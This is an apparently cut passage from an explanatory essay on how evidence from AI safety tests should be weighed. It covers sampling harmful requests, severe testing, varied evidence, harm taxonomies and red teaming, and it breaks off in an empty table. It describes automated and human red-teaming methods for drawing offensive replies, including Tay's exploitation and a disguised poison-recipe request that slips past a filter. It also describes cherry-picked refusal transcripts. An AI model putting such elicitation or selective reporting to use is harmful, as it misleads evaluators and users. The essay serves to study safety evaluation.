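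Vranas (2003) objected in *Hempel's Raven Paradox* to the assumption that the share of non-black things is the same whether or not the law is true. Supporters of the standard solution had hardly ever defended this assumption, although the claim of a tiny positive effect depends almost entirely on it. In the example above, if learning that the law was true lowered one's estimate of the share of non-black things by one part in a million, the white shoe would count slightly against the law. Vranas claimed only that nobody had given a good reason why the estimate must stay the same, not that it ought to change.

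Fitelson and Hawthorne avoid the assumption by proving less. Let q be the probability that the object is non-black divided by the probability that it is a raven, if the law is false, and let r be the same ratio if the law is true. A black raven favours the law more than a non-black non-raven does whenever

q − (1 − p) > pr

If q and r are equal, the condition holds as long as both are greater than 1. The result is only comparative and doesn't establish whether either observation supports the law. An evaluator choosing between two tests needs only this comparison.

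More recently, Karmon (2026) objects in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?* that people see vastly more non-black non-ravens than ravens, so many negligible contributions could add up. The logarithms of likelihood ratios add across independent observations. If p is 0.9, a black raven contributes ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. The non-black non-ravens that a person can expect to see for each raven together contribute about 0.1, nearly as much. Karmon concludes that a satisfactory solution must give such objects no weight.

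Including black things that are not ravens changes the total. Under the standard assumptions, these count very slightly against the law, which Vranas discusses and considers harmless. If black things also far outnumber ravens, a random sample contains enough of them to contribute about −0.1 per raven, which cancels the support from non-black things that are not ravens. Someone who looks at random objects of every colour therefore learns about the colour of ravens almost entirely from ravens.

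### When an instance counts against the law

Even a black raven can be bad news for the law. Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, gave an example with crows. We know that we live in one of two worlds:

| | Black crows | White crows | Other birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Second world | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Somebody draws a bird at random from our world, and it is a black crow. The probability of this is about 1 in 10,000 in the first world and about 1 in 1,000 in the second. The observation therefore favours the second world, where not all crows are black, by a factor of about 10.

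Good split the evidence into two parts. Learning that the bird is a crow favours the second world by a factor of about 10, because crows are ten times as common there. Learning that this crow is black favours the first world, but only by a factor of 1.001, because all but one of the 1,001 crows in the second world are black too. The intuition that an instance must support a law comes from the second part alone.

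Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, replied that Nicod's criterion concerns the statement that something is a crow and black, without any other information, whereas Good had added a detailed description of two possible worlds. Fitelson and Hawthorne accept that Good's example does not settle that narrower question. They credit later work by Patrick Maher with showing that an instance can fail to support a law even without background knowledge. Evaluators always have some background knowledge, so Good's version is the relevant one for them.

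The same thing could happen in an audit, with harmful requests in place of crows. Suppose an auditor has logs from one of two products. The first received 100 harmful requests and refused them all. The second received 1,001, refused 1,000 and complied with one. Each also handled a million harmless requests. If the auditor draws one log entry at random and finds a refused harmful request, the odds shift by a factor of about 10 towards the product that contains a failure. If the auditor instead selects a harmful request and then reads the reply, only the share of harmful requests refused matters, and the same refusal is very weak evidence for the product without failures.

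### How the evaluator picked the case

Paul Horwich's treatment of the raven problem in *Probability and Evidence* (1982) centres on how the evidence was obtained. Two people may each observe a black raven, though only one of them has tested the law that all ravens are black. That person picked a raven and then checked its colour, and a white one would have refuted the law. Nothing the other person found could have refuted it, because they picked a black object and then checked its species, and no black object contradicts the law.

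We can test the claim that all ravens are black by checking the colour of a raven or by checking whether a non-black thing is a raven. Similarly, we can test the claim that "the model refuses every harmful request" by sampling harmful requests and reading the replies, or by sampling compliant replies and reading the requests. Suppose a log holds a million requests, 10,000 of them harmful, and the model complied with every harmless request. The rival hypothesis is that it also complied with 100 of the harmful ones.

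| Sample from | Then check | Chance that one draw reveals a violation, if the rival is true |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | The reply | 1 in 100 |
| Compliant replies | The request | 1 in 9,901 |
| Refusals | The request | 0 |
| Harmless requests | The reply | 0 |

The same 100 violations are in both the 10,000 harmful requests and the 990,100 compliant replies. Each clean draw from the harmful requests has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, so 299 clean draws bring the combined ratio down to 1/20. An evaluator who draws from the compliant replies needs about 29,700 clean draws for the same result, hardly fewer than when drawing from the whole log.

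Whether to search the harmful requests or the compliant replies for violations depends on which group is smaller. In a public contest to break a model's safeguards, nearly all requests are harmful and the model refuses most of them. Suppose such a contest produces 990,000 harmful requests and 5,000 compliant replies, with 100 violations. One in 50 compliant replies is a violation, while only one in 9,900 harmful requests leads to one, so the evaluator should read the compliant replies.

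Practical difficulties can also favour sampling compliant replies over sampling harmful requests, even though it is less efficient. To sample harmful requests, an evaluator first has to identify them, usually with an automatic filter. If users disguise a request for a poison recipe as a chemistry exercise and the filter misses it, sampling from the filtered set will never find the failure. An evaluator who reads compliant replies can still find it.

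Sampling refusals cannot reveal a violation of the safety claim, though it is useful for measuring how often the model refuses requests it should have answered. Vranas gives the corresponding calculation for objects drawn only from the non-ravens. If the share of non-black things among them does not depend on whether all ravens are black, finding a non-black one does not change the probability of that law, since the law was "at no risk of being falsified".

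In the extreme case, a developer selects test cases by their results. If it publishes 50 transcripts because they are refusals, a reader will see 50 refusals whether the model never fails or fails half the time, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1. The same 50 transcripts would be evidence if the developer had fixed the list of requests first and then published every reply.

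### When it is sound to test where you expect to be right

Sampling harmful requests tests the claim in the cases it is about. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, called this the positive test strategy, in which people check cases where their hypothesis predicts that the property of interest will occur. Many psychologists had considered it a bias, largely because of an experiment that Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told participants that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed that the numbers had to increase by two and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was any increasing sequence, so all of these triples fitted, and many participants confidently announced the wrong rule.

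Klayman and Ha traced the failure to how the guess related to the true rule. Every triple that increases by two is also an increasing sequence, so positive tests, which try triples that fit the guess, could never contradict it. When the guess and the true rule only partly overlap, positive tests can contradict the guess, and they are often more efficient than testing triples that don't fit it.

Suppose a tester believes a model fails on harmful requests written as stories and on nothing else. These stories make up 1% of the available requests, and the model fails on 1% of requests, but only 0.8% of requests are in both groups. The tester is therefore wrong about the 0.2% of requests that are stories the model handles safely, and about another 0.2% that are not stories but make it fail. A test on a story contradicts the hypothesis 20% of the time (0.2/1), while a test on any other request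 contradicts it about 0.2% of the time (0.2/99). Klayman and Ha proved that if the suspected group and the real group are equally large and each covers less than half of all cases, a positive test (one on a case from the suspected group) is more likely to expose an error than a test on a case outside it.

The strategy doesn't work if the fault is broader than the tester thinks. If the tester expects failures on stories but the model fails on every kind of role-play, the model will fail every story test as predicted, and the tester will never discover the other failures. Developers have the same problem when they repair a reported jailbreak and retest only prompts that resemble the report. Successful retests are evidence that the repair works on those prompts, but only weak evidence that it fixes the wider fault.

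### Expected information gain

An evaluator has to choose a case before seeing the result, so it helps to average over the results that might occur. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed measuring an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy. If u is the probability that the model is unsafe, the entropy in bits is

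h(u) = −u log₂ u − (1 − u) log₂(1 − u)

Entropy is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the evaluator is certain. The expected information gain of a test case is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy afterwards:

gain = h(u) − [P(fail) h(u after a failure) + P(pass) h(u after a pass)]

In the first of the two tests from the earlier discussion of likelihood ratios, unsafe models fail 80% of the time and safe models 20%. Starting from even odds, the probability that the model is unsafe becomes 80% after a failure and 20% after a pass. Either result reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.278 bits.

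In the second test, unsafe models fail 4% of the time and safe models 1%. A failure again raises the probability that the model is unsafe to 80%, but only 2.5% of tests end in failure. A pass, which happens in the other 97.5%, lowers the probability from 50% to 49.2% and leaves the entropy at 0.9998 bits. The expected information gain is 0.007 bits. The first test therefore provides about 39 times as much information on average, although a failure has the same likelihood ratio of 4 in both tests.

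| Share of unsafe models that fail | Share of safe models that fail | Expected gain at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.278 bits |
| 4% | 1% | 0.007 bits |
| 99% | 96% | 0.007 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

Replacing easy cases with difficult ones does not necessarily help. The third case in the table is so hard that nearly every model fails it, and its expected gain is the same as that of the case nearly every model passes. The last row shows that even a case of medium difficulty can be worthless. Half of the models might fail a trick question about dates, but if safe and unsafe models are equally likely to fail it, the result does not help tell them apart.

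The ranking can change as testing goes on. Once the evaluator knows the result for one prompt, a reworded version that always gives the same result has an expected gain of zero, which is one reason to vary the cases. Evaluators can also make good use of a small budget by choosing each case based on the results so far.

This method has weaknesses that random selection does not. Someone has to estimate how often safe and unsafe models would fail each case, for example by running the case on models with a known fault, and if the estimate is bad, the whole budget can be spent on the wrong cases. The calculation also covers only the hypotheses on the evaluator's list. If "unsafe" means "gives out poison recipes", a question about medical dosages may have an expected gain of zero, even if the model's dosage advice is dangerous. A random sample of real use would include some dosage questions whether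 or not anyone had thought of the problem.

Expected gain also treats equal reductions in uncertainty as equally valuable. Suppose the regulator will approve release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from even odds, a single run of the best test in the table can lower them only to 1 to 4. That run can provide a lot of information, but it cannot change the decision on its own. An evaluator informing a particular decision should plan a series of tests that could reach the decision threshold, and should compare the consequences of the possible errors.

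### Severe tests

Some philosophers and statisticians who also favour demanding tests reject the Bayesian account of why they matter. Karl Popper argued that agreement with a theory is easy to find if you look for it, and that it counts only when it results from a serious attempt to refute the theory. He measured a test's severity by comparing how probable a result is if the theory is true with how probable it is on background knowledge alone. A test is severe if the theory predicts something we would not otherwise expect.

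Deborah Mayo made the idea a requirement on statistical procedures. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) and earlier work, she holds that data are good evidence for a claim only if they agree with it and the procedure would very probably have produced less agreement if the claim were false. *Confirming the Null* (Dale, 2023) summarises the condition as a good-faith attempt at refutation that had a high chance of detecting an error.

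How severely a clean result tests a claim depends on the claim. By the earlier calculation, 3,000 clean random draws severely test the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But if the rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing a failure would have been only 26%, so the result is weak evidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Under Dale's three-way rule, data confirm a claim if the whole confidence interval lies within the range the claim allows, reject it if the whole interval lies outside that range, and are inconclusive otherwise. For example, 3,000 draws with no failures confirm a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, because the interval runs from 0 to 0.0998%. With only 300 such draws, the result is inconclusive. No finite number of draws can confirm a failure rate of exactly zero, because the interval always includes values above zero.

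Severity and Bayesian probability can lead to different conclusions from the same test. Suppose that 99 in 100 models of some type are unsafe, that unsafe models fail a test 95% of the time and that safe models never fail it. One of these models passes. The claim that it is safe has survived a severe test, but the odds that it is unsafe are still 99 × 0.05 to 1, or about 5 to 1, so a Bayesian would not release it. Mayo replies to such examples that the share of unsafe models in a population does not measure how well anyone has tested the claim about an individual model. That is true, but whoever decides on release needs to know whether the model is probably safe, and ignoring a reliable base rate makes the decision worse.

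A high chance of detecting a fault is also not enough by itself. Kaur's testing campaign would very probably expose an unsafe model, but it succeeds equally often against safe models, so surviving it is no evidence of safety. Mayo requires the result to agree with the claim. This condition excludes Kaur's campaign if agreement means that safe models are more likely than unsafe ones to produce the result. The evaluator then needs to know how safe models perform, which the phrase "severe test" does not make obvious.

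### Whether the plan matters once the result is known

The deepest disagreement is about whether results that could have occurred but did not should affect how we interpret the evidence. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence data provide about competing hypotheses depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes those data. Bayesian updating obeys this principle because it uses only the probability of the actual result. Confidence bounds and severity violate it because they also depend on what else the procedure might have produced.

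Suppose two evaluators each run 3,000 random tests and see one failure, on the last test. The first had planned to run exactly 3,000 tests, while the second had planned to stop at the first failure. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 0.16% for the first evaluator and 0.10% for the second, although their records are identical. For any failure rate p, the probability of the record is p(1 − p)^2999 under both plans, so the likelihood ratio between a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a rate of 1 in 10,000 is also the same, 0.67.

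Bayesians find it absurd that the meaning of identical records should depend on when the tester privately intended to stop. Mayo considers the intention relevant, because a tester who can stop whenever the results look good has more opportunities to mislead people. Reporting every result limits this danger. When two definite hypotheses are compared, the probability of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of k or more in favour of the false one is at most 1/k, however long the tester continues. A tester hoping for a misleading ratio of 100 will therefore succeed at most 1% of the time. Hiding unfavourable results removes that protection, and Bayesians agree that it changes the evidence.

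The choice of cases can still matter under the likelihood principle. In the raven and transcript examples, how somebody picked the object changed the probability of the observation, so it was part of the likelihood. The choice can be left out of the likelihood only if it depended only on the inputs and earlier recorded results, and the reader knows how probable a failure is on each chosen case under each hypothesis.

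The second condition rarely holds in safety testing. Suppose two testers run the same 100 prompts on a model and see no failures. One drew the prompts at random from a pool of 10,000, and the other picked them because similar models always pass them. A reader who knew how safe and unsafe models respond to each prompt could ignore how the prompts were chosen. Most readers do not know this, and the second tester's reason for choosing them shows that even an unsafe model would probably have passed. They should therefore give the second result less weight, whether they judge evidence by likelihoods or by severity.

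## The case for covering many kinds of case

Informative selection works only if the evaluator can list the rival hypotheses and estimate how often safe and unsafe models would fail each case. Evaluators often cannot do this for a new model. They can instead spread their tests over many kinds of request, including kinds that users rarely send, so that they are less likely to miss a fault confined to one kind. The philosophical argument for this is that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than repetitions of the same evidence.

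### Variety and the elimination of rivals

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, state that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, describes a standard example: Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. The botanist Robert Brown first saw it in pollen grains and suspected that their unusual shape was the cause. He then saw the same motion in other kinds of pollen, other organic matter and finally inorganic particles. Later experimenters changed the fluid, the container and the surroundings. The physicist Jean Perrin eventually cited these results as evidence for unseen movements within the fluid itself. Another thousand observations of the first pollen would have added little, because they would also have fit Brown's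 original guess.

Horwich explained the value of variety by the rivals it eliminates. Suppose the hypothesis H₁ predicts the evidence E with certainty, and H₂, H₃ and so on are its rivals. Bayes' theorem gives

P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁) / [P(H₁) + Σ P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ)], summed over the rivals

Two sets of evidence can affect H₁ differently only if they differ in P(E | Hᵢ), the probability of the evidence under each rival hypothesis. Evidence therefore confirms H₁ more when it is unlikely under the plausible rivals.

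For example, suppose an evaluator assigns a 40% probability to a model being safe and 20% to each of three possible faults: the model fails on a fifth of requests in Portuguese, on a fifth of role-play requests, or on a fifth of requests late in long conversations. Thirty clean tests in Portuguese nearly rule out the first fault but cannot detect the other two, so the probability that the model is safe rises only to 50%, and more Portuguese tests could not raise it above that. Ten clean tests of each kind raise it to 86%. When the faults are equally probable and equally severe, an even split is the best use of the thirty tests.

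Fitelson (1997), in *Wayne, Horwich, and Evidential Diversity*, showed that Horwich's argument requires both sets of evidence to support the hypothesis and to be equally probable if it is true. Fitelson also pointed out that evidence can be more varied in the everyday sense without eliminating more rival hypotheses. For example, spreading data points further apart on a graph may happen to place them all on a rival's curve. Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, constructed similar counterexamples for a large class of definitions of variety and concluded that Horwich's defence works only in a narrow domain.

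The same problem arises with test sets. Thirty short English prompts provide no evidence against the Portuguese fault or the long-conversation fault, even if each prompt is on a different topic. The cases need to differ in ways that might affect the model's behaviour.

### When the grader may be wrong

Another explanation for the value of variety is that independent methods rarely go wrong together. If each of three methods misleads 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three mislead only 1 time in 1,000. Schupbach objects that this does not describe the Brownian motion experiments, many of which shared nearly all their possible sources of error. The experiments were valuable because each changed the feature that a rival explanation depended on.

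Bovens and Hartmann (2003) found that even with independent errors the thesis has exceptions. They considered a source that is reliable with probability r. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth is. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, gives a simplified version of their model. Two positive reports have these likelihood ratios in favour of the hypothesis:

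two independent sources: [(r + a(1 − r)) / (a(1 − r))]²

one source used twice: (r + a²(1 − r)) / (a²(1 − r))

Two positive reports from a single source are stronger evidence than one from each of two independent sources whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than 0.5, where r is the chance that a source is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable source gives a positive report. Suppose an automatic grader has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable grader flags 20% of responses as harmful at random. Two flags from different graders then have a likelihood ratio of about 5.1, while two flags from the same grader have a ratio of about 7.3. A grader that flags at random would probably not have followed its first flag with a second, so two flags from the same grader are some evidence that it is reliable.

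Claveau replied that unreliable sources in science are usually biased in a constant direction. A grader that treats every mention of a chemical as harmful will flag the same harmless answer every time. If unreliable graders are biased this way, a second flag from the same grader adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 2.25, whereas flags from two independent graders still raise it to 5.1. This assumption is more realistic for most automatic graders, since their worst mistakes come from what they have learned to detect.

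Claveau then allowed sources to be partly independent and found new exceptions, in which slightly more independence weakened the evidence. These exceptions occurred only when each source had less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traced them to an inconsistent measure of partial independence and showed that they disappear under a simpler one. Other exceptions remain, including some in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, where Osimani and Landes studied sources that are biased towards positive reports. The condition that Landes gives for their model implies that one source provides better evidence than two only if a positive report from the biased source is stronger evidence than one from the reliable source, which would be odd.

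Claveau and Grenier describe an exception that matters more for coverage, because it concerns testing a second kind of case. Using their numbers, suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a general fault. A faulty model has a 33% chance of failing in any given category of request, and a sound one has a 1% chance. A single grader checks everything, and it has a 75% chance of being accurate, about an 8% chance of flagging everything and about a 17% chance of flagging nothing.

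The probability of a fault rises to 79% if the grader flags one category, but falls to 67% if it then flags a second. Even a faulty model would probably not fail in both, so a grader that flags everything becomes the more likely explanation. With a second, independent grader, the same two flags would raise the probability of a fault to 93%. An evaluator who adds categories should therefore also vary the method of scoring, or have people check a sample of the verdicts.

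Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb. In about 28% of the combinations of settings they examined, slightly more variety in what was tested did not strengthen the evidence. They warn against reading the 28% figure as a probability, since nobody knows which settings are common in practice.

### Prompts from one template

Evaluators often produce a large test set by writing a few templates and filling in different details. Prompts from the same template tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. Evaluators can measure this loss statistically.

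Suppose an evaluator writes m prompts from each template. Each result has variance σ², and two results from the same template have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of m results is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², divided by m²:

σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, is how much grouping multiplies the variance compared with the same number of independent results. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

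Suppose 520 prompts come in families of about 25, each family built from one template, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, so the 520 prompts give as much information as about 153 independent ones. If 1% of prompts fail overall, then once one prompt has failed, another from the same template has about an 11% chance of failing.

| Prompts per template | Effective size of 520 prompts, correlation 0.1 | Effective size of 520 prompts, correlation 0.5 |
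|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 520 |
| 5 | 371 | 173 |
| 25 | 153 | 40 |

Adding variants soon stops helping. However many prompts the evaluator writes, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by the correlation ρ. With 21 templates and a correlation of 0.1, that limit is about 210. If all prompts from a template give the same result, 520 clean prompts count as only 21 independent clean results. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 13% instead of 0.6%, even if the evaluator drew the templates at random.

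The correction applies when the evaluator wants to generalize to other templates. If the evaluator only wants to know how the model does on these 21 templates, extra variants are more useful, because differences between templates no longer add to the uncertainty.

### Dividing inputs into classes

Software engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether to spread tests deliberately. In partition testing, the tester divides a program's inputs into classes and runs at least one test from each. Most engineers considered random testing the worst method. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, disputed this with simulations in which random testing was often more cost-effective than partition testing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, also found little benefit from partitions as testers usually drew them. The benefit was greater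 when the classes were narrow and based on the faults that testers expected.

Weyuker and Jeng studied what makes partition testing efficient in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (1991). They proved that it is more effective than random testing if all classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests, according to *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 1995). Chen and Yu extended the result to classes of different sizes, provided that each receives tests in proportion to its size. Under certain conditions, allocating tests this way is the only form of partition testing that beats random testing wherever the failures are, according to *Proportional Sampling Strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001).

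Suppose 90% of requests are common and 10% are rare, the model fails on 5% of requests overall, and the evaluator can run ten tests. The model could be failing on half of the rare requests and none of the common ones, or on about 5.6% of the common requests and none of the rare ones.

| Ten tests | Chance of finding a failure if all failures are in the rare class | Chance if all failures are in the common class |
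|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 40% | 40% |
| 9 common, 1 rare | 50% | 40% |
| 5 common, 5 rare | 97% | 25% |

The proportional split is never worse than random draws. If class j makes up a share wⱼ of requests and fails at rate θⱼ, the chances that n tests miss every failure are

random: (1 − Σ wⱼθⱼ)^n

proportional: Π (1 − θⱼ)^(n wⱼ)

The quantity raised to the power n is the arithmetic mean of the classes' pass rates in the random case and their geometric mean in the proportional case. The geometric mean is never larger, so proportional selection is always at least as likely as random selection to find a failure. The uneven split has no such guarantee. It nearly always finds a failure in the rare class, but it has only a 25% chance of finding one in the common class because it runs fewer tests there.

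The guaranteed gain is often tiny. In the example of the company with 1,000 tests, 1% of requests are risky and the assistant fails on 1% of those. Random draws have a 9.52% chance of finding a failure, and a proportional split, with exactly ten risky requests, raises this to 9.56%. If the company instead divides its tests equally among 20 categories, one of them risky, the chance rises to about 39%. Nearly all the benefit of coverage for finding failures comes from testing rare classes more often than users encounter them.

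Part of the disagreement was about what testing is for. *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (Ntafos, 2001) notes that the early studies scored each method by its chance of detecting at least one failure. A method can do well on that score and still give a poor estimate of how often a program fails. In the film-review experiments by Asgari and colleagues, for example, one method that divided the reviews by the model's confidence found far more errors than random draws did, but often estimated the model's accuracy less well.

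The same experiments show that uneven sampling can backfire. Another method grouped the reviews by how uncertain the model's prediction was and sampled the groups unequally. On one set of reviews, it found an average of 3.5 errors per 200 tests, compared with about 16 for random sampling. An evaluator who oversamples some classes assumes that failures are more common there. For hazardous topics this is usually a sensible assumption, since an ordinary cooking question is unlikely to produce instructions for making poison. The evaluator can later reweight the results to estimate an overall failure rate.

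### Test sets built from lists of harms

Many safety test sets start from a taxonomy, a list of harmful topics or types of attack, and include prompts for each entry. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends that a red-teaming plan specify this list, the minimum number of cases per category, a range of difficulty within each category and the rules for scoring. One such test set is AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that Ghosh, Frase and colleagues described in 2025. It has 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, privacy and self-harm.

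A list of topics lets the evaluator see what a test set neglects. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked ten earlier test sets against a detailed list of unsafe topics and found over three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. A model could therefore do well on average while handling self-harm badly. Their own benchmark, *SORRY-Bench*, weights its 44 topics equally, with ten requests for each.

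Ten requests per topic is a small sample. A model that fails on one request in ten about some topic has a 35% chance of passing all ten. The benchmark also includes 20 linguistic variations of each request, such as other languages and dialects, which makes 8,800 prompts. These variations help test whether wording matters, but they do not replace new requests. If versions of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the 8,800 prompts would provide only as much information as about 840 independent ones.

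With a fixed budget, more categories mean fewer tests in each. Stanford AIMS Lab compares 50 testers who each spend an hour on a wide range of attacks with five experts who each spend ten hours on a single type. Both plans take 50 hours. The first covers more of the possible attacks, while the second produces the harder cases needed to tell very robust models apart.

The prompts in a category also may not test what its label describes. Stanford AIMS Lab cites examples that Chouldechova and colleagues published in 2026, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps that a test set counted as harmful. Answering that request is not unsafe, so such prompts add to a category's size without testing for the harm it names. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test set of only harmful requests, so Stanford AIMS Lab advises including harmless ones as well.

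### The missing class

The central weakness of coverage is that it always depends on how cases are classified. A test set can include every category on a list and miss the one kind of request on which the model fails, because nobody put it on the list. *Does Evidential Variety Depend on How the Evidence Is Described?* (2022) makes a related criticism of two Bayesian accounts of variety, arguing that under each of them, which of two bodies of evidence is more varied depends on how one divides them into parts. Likewise, the same 100 prompts about drugs can cover one category on a short list and ten on a longer one.

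Lists of harms mostly sort requests by topic, but a fault may depend on the language, the length of the conversation or the tools that the model can use. Testing every combination of these quickly becomes unmanageable. With 44 topics, ten languages, five conversation lengths and six sets of tools, one test of each combination would take 13,200 tests. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of features, which here takes at least 440 tests. Those tests could still miss a fault that appears only for one topic in one language in long conversations.

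Random draws from real use have an advantage here because they include unlisted kinds of request as often as users send them. Calculator hacking, which OpenAI's researchers measured in real ChatGPT traffic, is a fault that a list of dangerous topics would not suggest. Random draws can also show how incomplete a list is. In 1953 I. J. Good, who later devised the crow example, published an estimate that he credited to Alan Turing. After n random draws, the probability that the next one is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n. If 30 kinds of request appear exactly once in a sample of 1,000 requests, about 3% of requests in real use belong to kinds that the sample missed. The estimate does not show what those requests are or how often the model fails on them.

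## The case for searching for failures

A test set built from a list of harms gives each category its planned number of tests, regardless of how the model performs. If a model passes its first fifty questions about fraud and fails two of its first five about self-harm, testers still ask the rest of the fraud questions. Adversarial selection instead directs further tests to the areas where the model has failed. This kind of testing is usually called red teaming. *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which red teaming means examining an AI system methodically to find out what harmful things it can do or produce. Unlike ordinary users, red teamers want the model to misbehave.

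### When the average is not enough

A failure rate that looks tiny can still be far too high. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical self-driving car company that considers one crash bad enough to cancel the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles. A car that crashes once per 10 million miles would do ten times as much harm as good, yet a test of one million randomly chosen miles would have about a 90% chance of showing no crashes.

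The average is still the right quantity for that company, but random tests are an expensive way to measure it. In other cases the average is the wrong estimand. If a single failure is intolerable, the evaluator needs to know whether any input that a user could send would cause one. The quantity of interest is then the worst case:

max f(x), over all inputs x that a user could send

The deployment probabilities P(x) do not appear in this expression, so an input counts in full even if hardly anyone would type it by accident.

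The worst case also matters when users look for weaknesses themselves. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". A random sample of friendly conversations would have been unlikely to reveal the weakness.

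Searching can also save effort, because it skips the many ordinary requests that a model would pass whether or not it had the fault.

### How people and programs search

The simplest search is to ask people to attack the model. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Anthropic, 2022) released 38,961 such attacks and compared four types of model at three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Among models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, larger ones were harder to attack. The other three types, including a plain language model and one instructed to behave well, showed no such trend. These attacks help show how hard it is to make a model fail, which is useful to know and which its failure rate in ordinary use does not measure.

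Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes structured red teaming, in which testers work through assigned categories, from unstructured red teaming, in which they try whatever occurs to them. Unstructured testing can find faults that nobody had listed, but nobody knows how difficult the resulting cases are, or which categories they cover, until the testing is over.

Programs can try far more inputs than people can. Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions for a second, a chatbot based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. A classifier trained to recognise offensive text then scored the chatbot's answers. At first the researchers did not steer the search. They had the first model continue a list of questions to ask someone until it had written half a million, and 3.7% of these drew an offensive reply.

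They then used the results to guide the question-writing model. In one version, they gave it earlier questions as examples, favouring those that had drawn more offensive replies. A question whose reply had scored 0.9 for offensiveness was about 3,000 times as likely to be used as an example as one whose reply had scored 0.1. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the earlier ones and were about as varied.

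The most aggressive version used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward, to train the question-writing model to draw offensive replies from the chatbot. More than 40% of its questions then did so, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the model had learned to keep asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Like prompts from one template, thousands of such questions mostly show the same failure mode. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the original question-writing model kept the questions more varied but made them less successful.

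People and programs also tend to find different faults. In Perez and colleagues' human-written comparison set, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% from the unsteered program and at most 19% from the versions trained by reinforcement learning. A chatbot that misbehaves only when provoked would do badly on the human-written questions, while one that answers innocent questions offensively might do worse on the program-written ones.

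A program that searches for high scores will also find the grader's mistakes. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that no human participant got a reply that the classifier rated more than 50% likely to be toxic, while the automated search found many. One prompt that counted as a success was a question about whether a cat was a good friend. The model politely replied that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient, which is wrong but hardly toxic. The classifier rated the reply 99% likely to be toxic.

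Suppose a program tries 100,000 inputs, of which ten cause real failures, and the classifier catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Only 9% of the roughly 110 flagged replies are real failures. That many false alarms would ruin an estimate of the failure rate, but a person can read 110 replies in an afternoon and keep the ten that matter. Perez and colleagues recommend using an unreliable classifier this way, to suggest candidates for further checks. Failures that the classifier misses are a worse problem, because nobody will read them.

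### Learning from weaker agents

The hardest failures to find are rare ones in tests scored only as pass or fail, because a long run of passes gives no clue about where to search next. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind developed a way to address this problem. They tested agents that had learned by trial and error to drive a simulated racing car or keep a simulated humanoid standing. A failure was any collision with a wall for the car and a fall for the humanoid. Each test, called an episode, began from a randomly drawn starting condition, which was the shape of the track for the car and the initial pose for the humanoid.

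The finished humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for the researchers to learn which poses were dangerous from its falls alone. Earlier versions had fallen much more often, so the researchers used the training records to train a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from the starting condition and how far training had progressed.

To search for a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. Running the predictor takes almost no computation compared with running an episode, so the search can reject thousands of easy cases. Every case it selects could still have come up in ordinary operation.

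| Median over five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
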